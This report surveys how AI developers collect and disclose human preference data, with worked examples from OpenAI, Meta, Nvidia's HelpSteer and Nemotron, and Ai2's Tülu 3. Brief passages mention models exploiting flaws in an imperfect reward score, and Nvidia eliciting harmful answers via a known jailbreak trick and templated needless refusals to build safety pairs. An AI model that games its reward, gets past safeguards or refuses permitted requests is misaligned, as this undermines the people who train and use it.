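# Human preference data in the technical reports of AI models, 2024 to 2026

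## What preference data are and what a full account of them would contain

Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge found better. The judge may be a paid worker (an annotator), a user of the product or another AI model. Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these records in post-training, which is all the training done after the underlying language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus.

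Training a model only to predict text does not produce a good assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this to the difference between predicting the next word on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. One remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Its benefits level off fairly soon, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, calls this one of the core intuitions behind training on preferences. Meta reached the limit of SFT while building the model described in *Llama 2* (2023). Its staff compared 180 handwritten answers with answers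 from the model trained on such examples, and found that the model's were often competitive. They stopped at 27,540 written examples and concluded that annotators' effort might be more useful for comparing answers.

OpenAI's results gave the rest of the industry a reason to train on comparisons. Its annotators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on written examples and then on comparisons, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had neither kind of training. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the trained model's answers 85% of the time. These annotators had also supplied the training data, which would be a serious weakness on its own, but a separate group who had supplied none of it preferred the trained models at about the same rate.

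### One comparison, from prompt to training

Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* uses the example of a prompt asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which has no single correct answer. An annotator sees the prompt and two poems. In the lecture, one poem came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but in training both would normally come from the developer's own models. Even a single model can write two different poems for the same prompt, because it draws each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. The annotator picks the poem they prefer and may also note how much better it is. The prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem together make up one preference comparison.

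A preference label records only which response the annotator preferred, so the preferred response may still be poor. In 35% of the safety comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, both responses were unsafe.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the annotator's choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

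$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

which is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Suppose the reward model gives the first poem 1.5 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator prefers the first. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a coin toss; a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would make the same prediction.

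Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices people made. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first poem and 1.31 if she picked the second. The larger penalty produces a larger adjustment, which narrows or reverses the gap between the two rewards. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to imitate the annotators' taste, including on answers that no annotator has seen.

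The assistant then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, with no human labels. It also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted from its starting point, because a model trained long enough against an imperfect score will learn to exploit the score's flaws.

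Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pair but leaves out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows it (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). It scores each poem by how much more probable the poem is under the assistant being trained than under a frozen copy of the model the assistant started from. The two scores go into the same logistic formula, and training pushes the chosen poem's score above the rejected one's.

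Both methods share the formula's assumption that one number per answer can sum up what people want. Lambert doubts this. People's preferences change over time and with the framing of the question. They can also be circular, as when people prefer poem A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce those preferences.

### Four sources of reward

A human label is a preference judgement made by a person. An AI label is the same judgement made by a model, which reads the prompt and both answers, often with written guidance on what to favour. Training on AI labels is called AI feedback. In one well-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and the model applies them to answers. Coyne notes that AI labels are much cheaper than human ones and that early studies found them about as good, or better, on benchmarks. But AI labels do not always match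 human ones. In 2023 Meta asked GPT-4, a weak judge by present standards, which of two answers was better. It matched the company's annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons, against 63.2% for a reward model that Meta had trained on such data.

In a data file, an AI label looks the same as a human one, and both go into the same formula. If a developer publishes only the total number of preference pairs, readers therefore cannot tell how many involved a person.

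Some rewards come from a program instead of human judgment. The program can check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and a reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. These checks can also produce preference pairs. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lower-case letters only. The developer runs the prompt once with the lower-case rule and once without it, then marks the answer that follows the rule as the chosen one, so no annotator has to compare the two.

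A rubric reward comes from a model that grades a single answer against a written list of criteria. For the goldfish poem, the criteria might be a goldfish, a hopeful tone and fewer than twelve lines. Any human judgement goes into the list. Developers combine all four sources and mostly keep the proportions private. Lambert wrote in 2026 that nobody outside the developers knows the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models.

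### The checklist

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions to examine the public documents of six model families from five companies. The questions include how developers hire annotators, what form the judgements take, how many judgements there are and whether anyone filters them. They don't cover pay, agreement between annotators, the models that wrote the answers, or the share of labels that came from humans. With those added, a full account of a model's preference data would contain nine things.

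- The number of comparisons, with the unit. Ouyang and colleagues gave 33,207 training prompts for their reward model, each with four to nine answers for an annotator to rank. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the prompts stand for somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less the ties, which OpenAI dropped. The origin of the prompts is a separate matter from the origin of the labels. Chalkidis took some 41,000 of OpenAI's prompts for preferences collected from customers. The customers had only written the prompts, and contractors did the ranking.

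- The number of annotators and how the developer chose them. OpenAI favoured candidates who agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Anthropic in 2022, by Coyne's account, did not filter on agreement and picked crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. Coyne takes OpenAI's annotators to be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, and Anthropic's to be giving independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful. A reader needs to know which job the annotators had before deciding whether the developer picked the right people.

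- Pay and location. These bear on the annotators' working conditions, and quite possibly on their judgements. Chalkidis argues that silence about how companies collect human feedback hides the labour behind it.

- The written instructions. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The same pair of answers could get opposite labels under the two rules. Lambert says labs normally keep these documents to themselves. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions and later took them down, and he recovered a copy.

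- The rating scale. A five-point scale has a middle position for ties, while the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work forced a choice. Most developers then reduce the answer to chosen and rejected. Meta kept more of it for Llama 2: annotators marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and the training formula demanded a wider gap in reward where the stated preference was stronger.

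- Agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes agreement among annotators, which tests consistency, from agreement between annotators and experts, which developers use to decide whom to keep. Low agreement may mean careless work or close answers. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time where they had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where they had called the difference negligible, barely above chance. Coyne adds that if annotators are supposed to represent a divided public, high agreement is the wrong thing to ask for.

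- Which models wrote the answers. Lambert holds that the best comparisons are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. Meta's explanation is that a reward model loses accuracy on kinds of answer it has not met, and each round of training changes the kind. For Llama 2 it therefore kept collecting comparisons of its latest versions, with the two answers drawn from different variants, a practice it carried over to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

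- How much data the developer discarded. Anthropic in 2022 threw out every comparison in which the annotator had expressed only the weakest preference. Meta left out safety comparisons where the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one. Lambert expects buyers to scrap much of the first batches in a contract, even a small one of about $500,000. The number collected and the number used can be far apart.

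- The human share of the labels. Meta's table of preference data for Llama 2 lists 2.9 million comparisons. It had commissioned just under half of them itself. Most of the rest came from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and 33,139 were synthetic. Whether votes on a website belong with paid judgements made under instructions is a matter of definition, so a bare percentage needs its definition beside it.

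Most of what Chalkidis found came from papers of 2022 and 2023, which set the baseline for later reports. OpenAI disclosed in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors through the platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, that they had passed a screening test, and that they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%), and 17 of the 19 thought the pay was fair. Meta reported in 2023 that it had collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 batches, and it also gave its rating scale, its procedure and its reward models' accuracy. Chalkidis found neither the number of Meta's annotators nor anything about their backgrounds.

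### The kinds of evidence

The evidence for models released since then varies in strength. Open datasets are the strongest, because anyone can count the labels, measure how often they agree and see which models wrote the answers, but few developers publish them. Long technical reports describe a procedure and give some figures, which readers must take on the developer's word. Short reports and announcements establish little beyond what a company chose to make public. System cards, the documents that accompany a release, deal mostly with safety tests. If any of these sources does not mention human labels, the developer may still have used them.

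Outside scoring projects ask many companies the same questions, so the companies can be compared, but only on what they disclose. Contracts, leaked instructions and annotators' accounts can reveal pay, instruction wording and working conditions that companies leave out, though usually for one project at one time. In controlled experiments, researchers train otherwise similar models on human or AI labels and compare the results. These experiments can show how much the choice of labels affects the finished model, but not which kind a particular company used.

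## Nvidia's HelpSteer labels and the Nemotron reports

Nvidia trains language models under the name Nemotron and has published much of the human feedback used to train them as a series of datasets called HelpSteer. Anyone can download these datasets and build products with them, because their CC-BY-4.0 licence requires little more than credit.

The licence is part of the reason why people made the labels. By late 2023 other groups were building preference datasets with GPT-4 as the judge. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that the companies selling such models forbid customers to use the outputs to develop competing ones, so a company that trained on GPT-4's judgements would run a legal risk. Nvidia's staff also doubted the quality of those judgements. On a test where the better answer was known, GPT-4 picked it 86.0% of the time, well behind the best reward models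 trained on human labels, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later noted in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers. OpenAI owns GPT-4 and has no such legal problem, so Nvidia's choice is weak evidence about what other companies do.

### HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released in June 2024, contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and the rest were Nvidia's own, mostly for office tasks such as summarising a document. Nvidia kept the users' messages and discarded ChatGPT's replies, again for licensing reasons. Where a conversation had several turns (29% of the set), one of Nvidia's models wrote the missing replies. The team also removed prompts in other languages and prompts containing code, because the annotators worked in English and were not programmers.

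Three generations of Nvidia models wrote 86% of the answers. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote 8%, and annotators at Scale AI wrote 6%. The two answers to a prompt always came from different sources. About a sixth of all the answers came from 340-billion-parameter models of the generation Nvidia was then training, so the data were only partly on-policy.

For HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 annotators in the United States, working through Scale AI, rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other so that the scores would be comparable. They did not choose between the answers, but a preference can be inferred from the difference in scores. Nvidia describes the dataset as about 10,000 human preferences, which correspond to some 320,000 individual scores, since three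 annotators scored each answer on five attributes.

In the original HelpSteer of 2023, only one annotator had rated each answer. Nvidia now required at least three, and brought in two more if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. This allowed the team to measure agreement, for which it used quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

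Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one annotator gave score $i$ and another gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two had scored independently. Because the difference is squared, a disagreement of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Annotators agreed poorly in the first batches, with a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence. Nvidia and Scale AI then settled unclear cases in the guidelines, such as whether coherence ratings should take earlier turns into account. They kept only the three closest ratings of each answer, had at least two people review every annotation, and dropped annotators who kept disagreeing with the rest. Kappa for helpfulness rose to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after they removed prompts on which the remaining ratings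 differed by more than 2 points. In total, Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations.

Some of that rise presumably reflects clearer instructions, but some comes from removing people who disagree, which raises agreement whatever the reason for the disagreement. Wang and colleagues concede that annotators can differ because of taste as well as misunderstanding, and they chose the 2-point limit as a compromise.

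In October 2024 Nvidia added a set of direct comparisons called HelpSteer2-Preference. It has 9,125 samples, each with three to five independent judgements. After similar filtering, the judgements had a kappa of 0.878. Nvidia again took the prompts from ShareGPT and excluded code and languages other than English.

### HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, is more than four times as large. Its 40,476 comparisons cover general requests (18,638), science and mathematics (4,918), code in 14 programming languages (8,857) and text in 13 languages other than English (8,063). The code and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, and the others came from WildChat-1M, a larger and more recent collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

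Seventeen models generated the answers, including one from Nvidia and others from Google, Mistral, Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake. Nvidia chose models that were popular in August 2024 and had licences that allowed commercial use of their output, though it needed a contract for two Mistral models.

Over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, science and code parts, and Translated, a language-services company, supplied those for the multilingual part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. In the general part, 57% of annotators were from the United States and 17% from Britain. In the code part, the largest groups were from the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). Wang and colleagues describe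 the principles for setting pay but give no amounts. Scale AI sets rates by project, skill and regional living costs, and Translated's annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

Nvidia published the annotators' instructions in full. Annotators first rate each answer on the same five attributes as in HelpSteer2, then state a preference and justify it in a sentence or two. The preference should depend first on helpfulness, then on correctness, then on clarity. Length and complexity count only when everything else is equal, and if two answers tie, the annotator should slightly prefer the shorter one. Annotators may use a search engine but not a chatbot. For code, they also judge whether the program has enough comments and follows an accepted style.

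The instructions also require annotators to skip prompts that ask for medical, legal or financial advice, for copyrighted text, or for anything unsafe, even in a fictional setting. HelpSteer3 therefore contains almost no human judgements about when a model should refuse, and Nvidia later had to get those from other sources.

### One HelpSteer3 item by hand

In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. Answer 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. Answer 2 gives the right date and city but names England. Annotators should prefer Answer 1, even though it has two errors and Answer 2 has only one, because the user asked who won.

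Annotators record their preference on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| −3 | Answer 1 is much better |
| −2 | Answer 1 is better |
| −1 | Answer 1 is slightly better |
| 1 | Answer 2 is slightly better |
| 2 | Answer 2 is better |
| 3 | Answer 2 is much better |
| −100 | Neither answer is valid |

Suppose five annotators give the invented scores −3, −3, −2, −1 and 1. Under Nvidia's rules, the item would have been removed if any of them had chosen "neither answer is valid". Nvidia keeps the three scores that agree most, here −3, −3 and −2, and drops the lukewarm −1 and the dissenting 1. It would also have removed the item if the three remaining scores differed by more than 2, but they differ by at most 1. Their average is −2.67, which rounds to −3, "much better". Averaging all five scores would have given −1.6, which rounds to −2, "better", so the filter made the label stronger.

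The scale has no zero, so if three scores are within 2 points of one another but don't all favor the same answer, they must be a mix of −1 and 1. The average of such a mix always rounds to 0, a tie. Nvidia includes ties in the download but leaves them out when it trains reward models. So in every comparison used for training, the three annotators whose scores were kept agreed on which answer was better.

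The agreement figure of 0.890 for HelpSteer3 describes the labels left after the filter removed the outliers, so it should not be taken as the rate at which 6,400 people agree about chatbot answers. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia published the agreement figures before and after filtering and the share of annotations it discarded. Its account of how it collected HelpSteer3 gives neither the agreement before filtering nor the share discarded.

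The vendor may also affect the labels. In the three parts that Scale AI handled, the labels cluster around "better" in either direction, while in Translated's part they cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from the older ShareGPT collection, may be easier and so separate the models less. The code prompts came from ShareGPT too but show the firmer pattern, which is some evidence that the prompt source alone doesn't explain the difference. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing from both vendors.

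### What reward models learned from the labels

Nvidia's main test of reward models in 2024 was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A reward model gets a task right if it scores the better answer higher. Nvidia's reward model, built from HelpSteer2 and the company's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, scored 92.0%, the highest result at the time. Cohere's best model scored 89.5%, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 84.7%.

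Nvidia compared four human datasets by training the same model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, on each. The model scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with Open Assistant (made by volunteers), 73.9% with the set Anthropic released in 2022, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 is about a tenth the size of Anthropic's set, so on this test careful labelling of newer answers mattered more than quantity. All these scores leave out an optional category made up of older datasets, where Nvidia's best model scored 67.4% and Cohere's scored 78.2%. Nvidia thinks its model did worse there because, unlike others, it had not been trained on those datasets.

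Each of these models learned to predict the five ratings an annotator would give, and a weighted sum of the five served as the reward. They did not use the Bradley-Terry formula. Nvidia argues that because longer answers tend to be better, a model trained only on chosen and rejected answers may learn to reward length. A model that has to predict verbosity as a separate number can distinguish length from quality.

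By 2025 Wang and colleagues regarded RewardBench as obsolete. The best models exceeded 95%, and the test had flaws that a model could exploit. In the mathematics tasks, for example, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones did not. The 92.0% score is best read as a record from June 2024. Nvidia moved to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The best reward models reported when the tests were released had scored 70.1% and 64.3%, respectively. Nvidia also returned to the Bradley-Terry approach and trained the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, on each dataset in turn. The table includes two collections that mix labels from people and AI models, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference.

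| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% |

Nvidia's main reported result is an improvement of about 10 points over the previous best. With the same starting model, the gain over HelpSteer2-Preference is about 5 points using whichever part of HelpSteer3 scores best on each test, and about 1 point or less using all of HelpSteer3. The 8,063 multilingual comparisons alone gave a better RM-Bench score than all 40,476 comparisons together.

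Length explains much of this. RM-Bench counts a task as hard when the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the better one. The model trained on the English parts picked the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when Nvidia paired the same short, correct answers with long, wrong ones. The model trained on the multilingual part fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English labels led the model to favour long answers even though the written instructions had told annotators to let length matter only in a tie, and then to favour the shorter answer.

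The effect of the instructions is more directly visible in the code part. A reward model trained on it alone got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding tasks right, barely better than guessing. The right answer in those tasks depends only on whether a program works, while Nvidia's annotators also judged comments and style.

High scores on such tests do not guarantee that a reward model will produce a better assistant. Nvidia used three reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B further and measured the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. The model scored 62.4 before this training, 87.0 after training with the English reward model, and 80.7 after training with an older Nvidia reward model. It reached only 69.8 with the multilingual reward model, which was the best of the three on RM-Bench.

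### Nemotron-4 340B: people train the judge

Nvidia first used HelpSteer2 on a large scale in Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company used only about 20,000 human-annotated items in all of post-training, half of them written examples for SFT and half from HelpSteer2. Models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training.

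The 10,000 HelpSteer2 items had an influence out of proportion to their number, because Nvidia used them to train the reward model that judged the rest of the data. Nvidia had Mixtral write prompts from lists of topics and keywords, and mixed in real user prompts from a public collection of chats. Models then wrote answers, and the reward model ranked them and filtered out weak ones. Most of the preference labels that reached Nemotron-4 therefore came from an AI model trained on human labels. Nvidia says it did this because collecting good data from people is slow and expensive.

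### Nemotron 3 Nano: a judge that reasons first

Eighteen months later, Nvidia described a different kind of judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025). The model is fairly small, with 31.6 billion parameters. Nvidia trained it with SFT on 18 million samples, whose answers came largely from other open models, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLHF, and a second round with verifiable rewards. Nvidia used human preferences only in the RLHF stage.

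Unlike an ordinary reward model, a generative one writes out an analysis before it gives any scores. Nvidia had tried this on the HelpSteer3 data earlier in 2025. It raised the best RM-Bench score from 82.4% to 84.2%, and it gained from combining all four parts of the data, which the ordinary kind did not. But it needed more than 100 times as much computing per judgement, and it worked only if the starting model had already learned to reason at length. It scored 53.4% on JudgeBench when it started from Llama 3.3 70B, against 75.1% with a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues thought at the time that it was much less practical for RLHF than an ordinary reward model, but Nvidia later used it for RLHF on Nano.

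The starting model for Nano's judge was Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so whatever preferences Alibaba had trained into it were there before Nvidia began. The judge reads the conversation, the latest request and two candidate answers. It reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Nvidia trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the recorded judgements:

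$$R = -\left(|\hat{a}-a| + |\hat{b}-b| + |\hat{k}-k| + 10F\right)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the recorded helpfulness scores of the two answers, $k$ is the recorded ranking, and a hat marks the judge's prediction of each. $F$ is 1 if the judge fails to give its scores in the required form and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted judgement loses 10 points. Suppose the labels are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge predicts 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1. It is off by 1 on both the first score and the ranking, so its reward is −2. A perfect match earns 0, the maximum. The reward doesn't depend directly on the written reasoning, so the reasoning improves only insofar as it leads to better scores.

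Two of the three sources of labels were HelpSteer3 and a commercially usable subset of a set of 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. The report does not give the size of this subset or the proportions of the three sources. An Arena vote normally records only which answer won, and Nvidia does not explain how it turned such votes into helpfulness scores and a six-step ranking.

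The third source was a synthetic safety dataset, covering material that HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip. No person compared the answers in it. For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is harmful. Nvidia obtained the harmful answers either by wrapping the prompt in a known trick for bypassing a model's safeguards, or by asking directly and using a classifier to pick out the harmful replies. For a harmless prompt, the chosen answer is a normal reply and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal, which Nvidia produced with a template. Five open models wrote the answers. Nano's judge therefore learned what makes an answer safe from Nvidia's rules for building these pairs, although it learned what makes one helpful from people.

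RLHF itself used 128 prompts at a time, with 16 answers from Nano to each. Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one with the next, which took 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to judge every pair. Each comparison included a written analysis. Every answer was judged twice, once in first position and once in second, to cancel any bias towards one position. An answer's base reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

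If the judge gives both answers in a pair the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie. The first answer gains 3.5 minus the ranking score, and the second loses the same amount. For example, if both answers scored 4 and the ranking is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. The rule is crude because it can put tied answers 3 or even 5 points apart, while answers the judge scored 5 and 4 stay 1 point apart. Nvidia calls the rule simple and reports no test of alternatives.

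The training also made Nano's responses grow rapidly longer, mostly in the private reasoning before the answer, which the judge never saw. Nvidia responded by rewarding brevity relative to the other responses in each group of 16. The shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall in between in proportion. Nvidia then subtracts the group's average weight, so that the adjustments sum to zero, and adds half of the result to the reward. In a group of three responses with reasoning of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens (word fragments), the weights would be 1, 0.75 and 0, and the adjustments about +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. The same calculation applies to the length of the visible answer. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each earn a further 0.5, but only if the response's base reward is in about the top fifth of its group, so that short, bad responses don't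 get this bonus.

Nvidia reports that this cut verbosity by 30% during training without loss of accuracy. It also means that Nano's final reward combines human preferences with a preference for brevity that Nvidia's engineers set by hand. The English HelpSteer3 labels had taught earlier reward models to favor longer responses.

Nvidia has published the judge, so outsiders can test it on answers of their choosing. The published scores for Nano describe the model after all stages of training, so it is hard to tell how much the human labels contributed. None of the 17 models that produced HelpSteer3's answers belongs to Nano's generation, so those labels were not on-policy. Nvidia relies on the judge to generalize to answers from newer models, and cites research finding that generative reward models generalize better than ordinary ones. The two larger models, Super and Ultra, came later, and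 Nano's recipe may not apply to them.

### Is any open model's human preference data fully open?

Nemotron-4 340B appears to be a counterexample to Lambert's claim that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data released together with the methods used to collect it. Its weights and reward model are public. According to Nvidia, the only human preference data used in its post-training was HelpSteer2, which anyone can download. The dataset's accompanying paper describes the sources of the prompts and answers, the vendor, the number of annotators, their guidelines, their agreement at each stage and the share of annotations discarded.

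Lambert's claim seems too strong as worded, though it could be defended with a narrower definition of preference data. HelpSteer2 consists of ratings, so it would not count if the term covered only comparisons. Lambert may also mean the kind of data that large developers buy, with repeated batches of comparisons between versions of the model in training, which HelpSteer2 does not resemble. Nvidia's 10,000 human-written SFT examples are a separate matter because they are not preference data.

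Nvidia documents only part of the human preference data behind Nemotron 3 Nano. It published HelpSteer3's annotation instructions and most of its collection methods, but it does not say which Arena votes it used or how it converted them. Visitors to a website cast those votes without written guidelines.

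## The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and OLMo, open data with mostly AI labels

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research laboratory in Seattle, publishes the data, code and intermediate models from its post-training. Nathan Lambert, the author of the textbook, is also the first author of Ai2's main report on post-training. His claim that no open model comes with fully open human preference data fits Ai2's own models, because their preference data is public but the judgements in it come from AI.

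Ai2 released Tülu 3 assistants with 8 and 70 billion parameters in November 2024 and one with 405 billion in January 2025. It built them on Llama 3.1 base models from Meta, which were trained only to predict text. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) wanted to narrow the gap between open methods and those that companies keep private. They point out that in November 2024 none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Ai2 trained the models with SFT on about 940,000 examples, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

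### From prompt to preference pair

Ai2 adapted a procedure from UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers of many models.

The Allen Institute first chose a mix of prompts it had already used for SFT, unused prompts from the same sources, and new prompts. The largest source was WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that Nvidia also used. Volunteers and paid workers wrote other prompts, and GPT-4o wrote some on request. The team removed training prompts that overlapped too much with the tests it planned to use.

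For each prompt, Ai2 then drew four models at random from a pool of 22 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from old, weak models such as Falcon 7B to Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o. For a smaller group of prompts, one of the two answers in each pair came from the Tülu model after SFT, which made those pairs on-policy.

GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, with a short reason for each rating. The rating guidelines, which people wrote and Ai2 published, reflect choices about what makes an answer good. Under honesty, for example, a confident but entirely wrong answer gets a 1, while "I don't know" gets a 3.

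Finally, Ai2 averaged the four ratings. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random pick from the lower-scoring answers became the rejected one. Suppose GPT-4o gave these invented ratings:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
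| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |

A is the chosen answer, and B, C and D are equally likely to be the rejected one. If B is drawn, the two answers' ratings differ by a quarter of a point, and a second round of ratings could easily reverse their order. DPO treats that pair the same as A against D, whereas Meta's formula for Llama 2 took the strength of a preference into account.

GPT-4o also judged some comparisons that included its own answers. Nvidia's researchers had noted that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers, so some of the Tülu labels may lean towards GPT-4o's style.

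### The released mixtures

Ai2 published 354,192 preference pairs and used overlapping selections from them for the two smaller models.

| Part | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT prompts, on-policy answers | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| SFT prompts, other models' answers | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| Prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | yes | yes |
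| WildChat prompts also used in SFT | 17,207 | yes | yes |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 82,783 | no | yes |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| Constraint prompts written by GPT-4o | 19,890 | yes | no |
| Total | 354,192 | 271,409 | 334,302 |

None of these parts contains human preference labels. The constraints are instructions that a program can check, such as a number of paragraphs or a word to avoid. No judge compared the answers in the last part of the table. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to drop one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected answer to the original.

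On-policy pairs make up 7% of the 8B model's mixture and 6% of the 70B model's, a small share for a project that advertises its on-policy data. The human contribution is in the prompts, the rating guidelines and some of the written answers that Ai2 used for SFT. Human preferences enter only indirectly, through what the judge, GPT-4o, learned from OpenAI's annotators. OpenAI has not published those data, so Tülu 3's openness does not extend to the judge or the human preferences behind it.

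Ai2 took 10,000 random UltraFeedback prompts with their answers, had five models label them, and trained a model on each set of labels. It scored each trained model by its average on 12 tests covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety.

| Judge | Average score after training |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
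| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

The first three are within 0.3 points of each other. Changing only the random seed during SFT moved the 8B model's average by as much, so the order of those three means little. Ai2 could have used Llama 3.1 405B, which has public weights, with almost no loss in performance, but chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheaper per request and fast in large batches. The comparison included no human labels, and it measured how each judge's labels affected test scores rather than how often the judge agreed with people.

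### Why Ai2 used no human labels

Lambert and colleagues mostly cite results, convenience and licences as reasons for their choice of data. Their early experiments had shown that the UltraFeedback procedure worked well. They say synthetic data in general is cheaper than human writing and easier to tailor to a purpose. Cost may well have influenced the choice of labels too, but that is an inference.

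Ai2 dropped one human-labelled set, Nvidia's HelpSteer2, for licensing reasons. Its prompts came from ShareGPT, which Ai2 excluded because the people who posted their conversations there had not agreed to their use in training. Nvidia drew its legal limits differently, using ShareGPT prompts but avoiding GPT-4's judgements, which Ai2 used.

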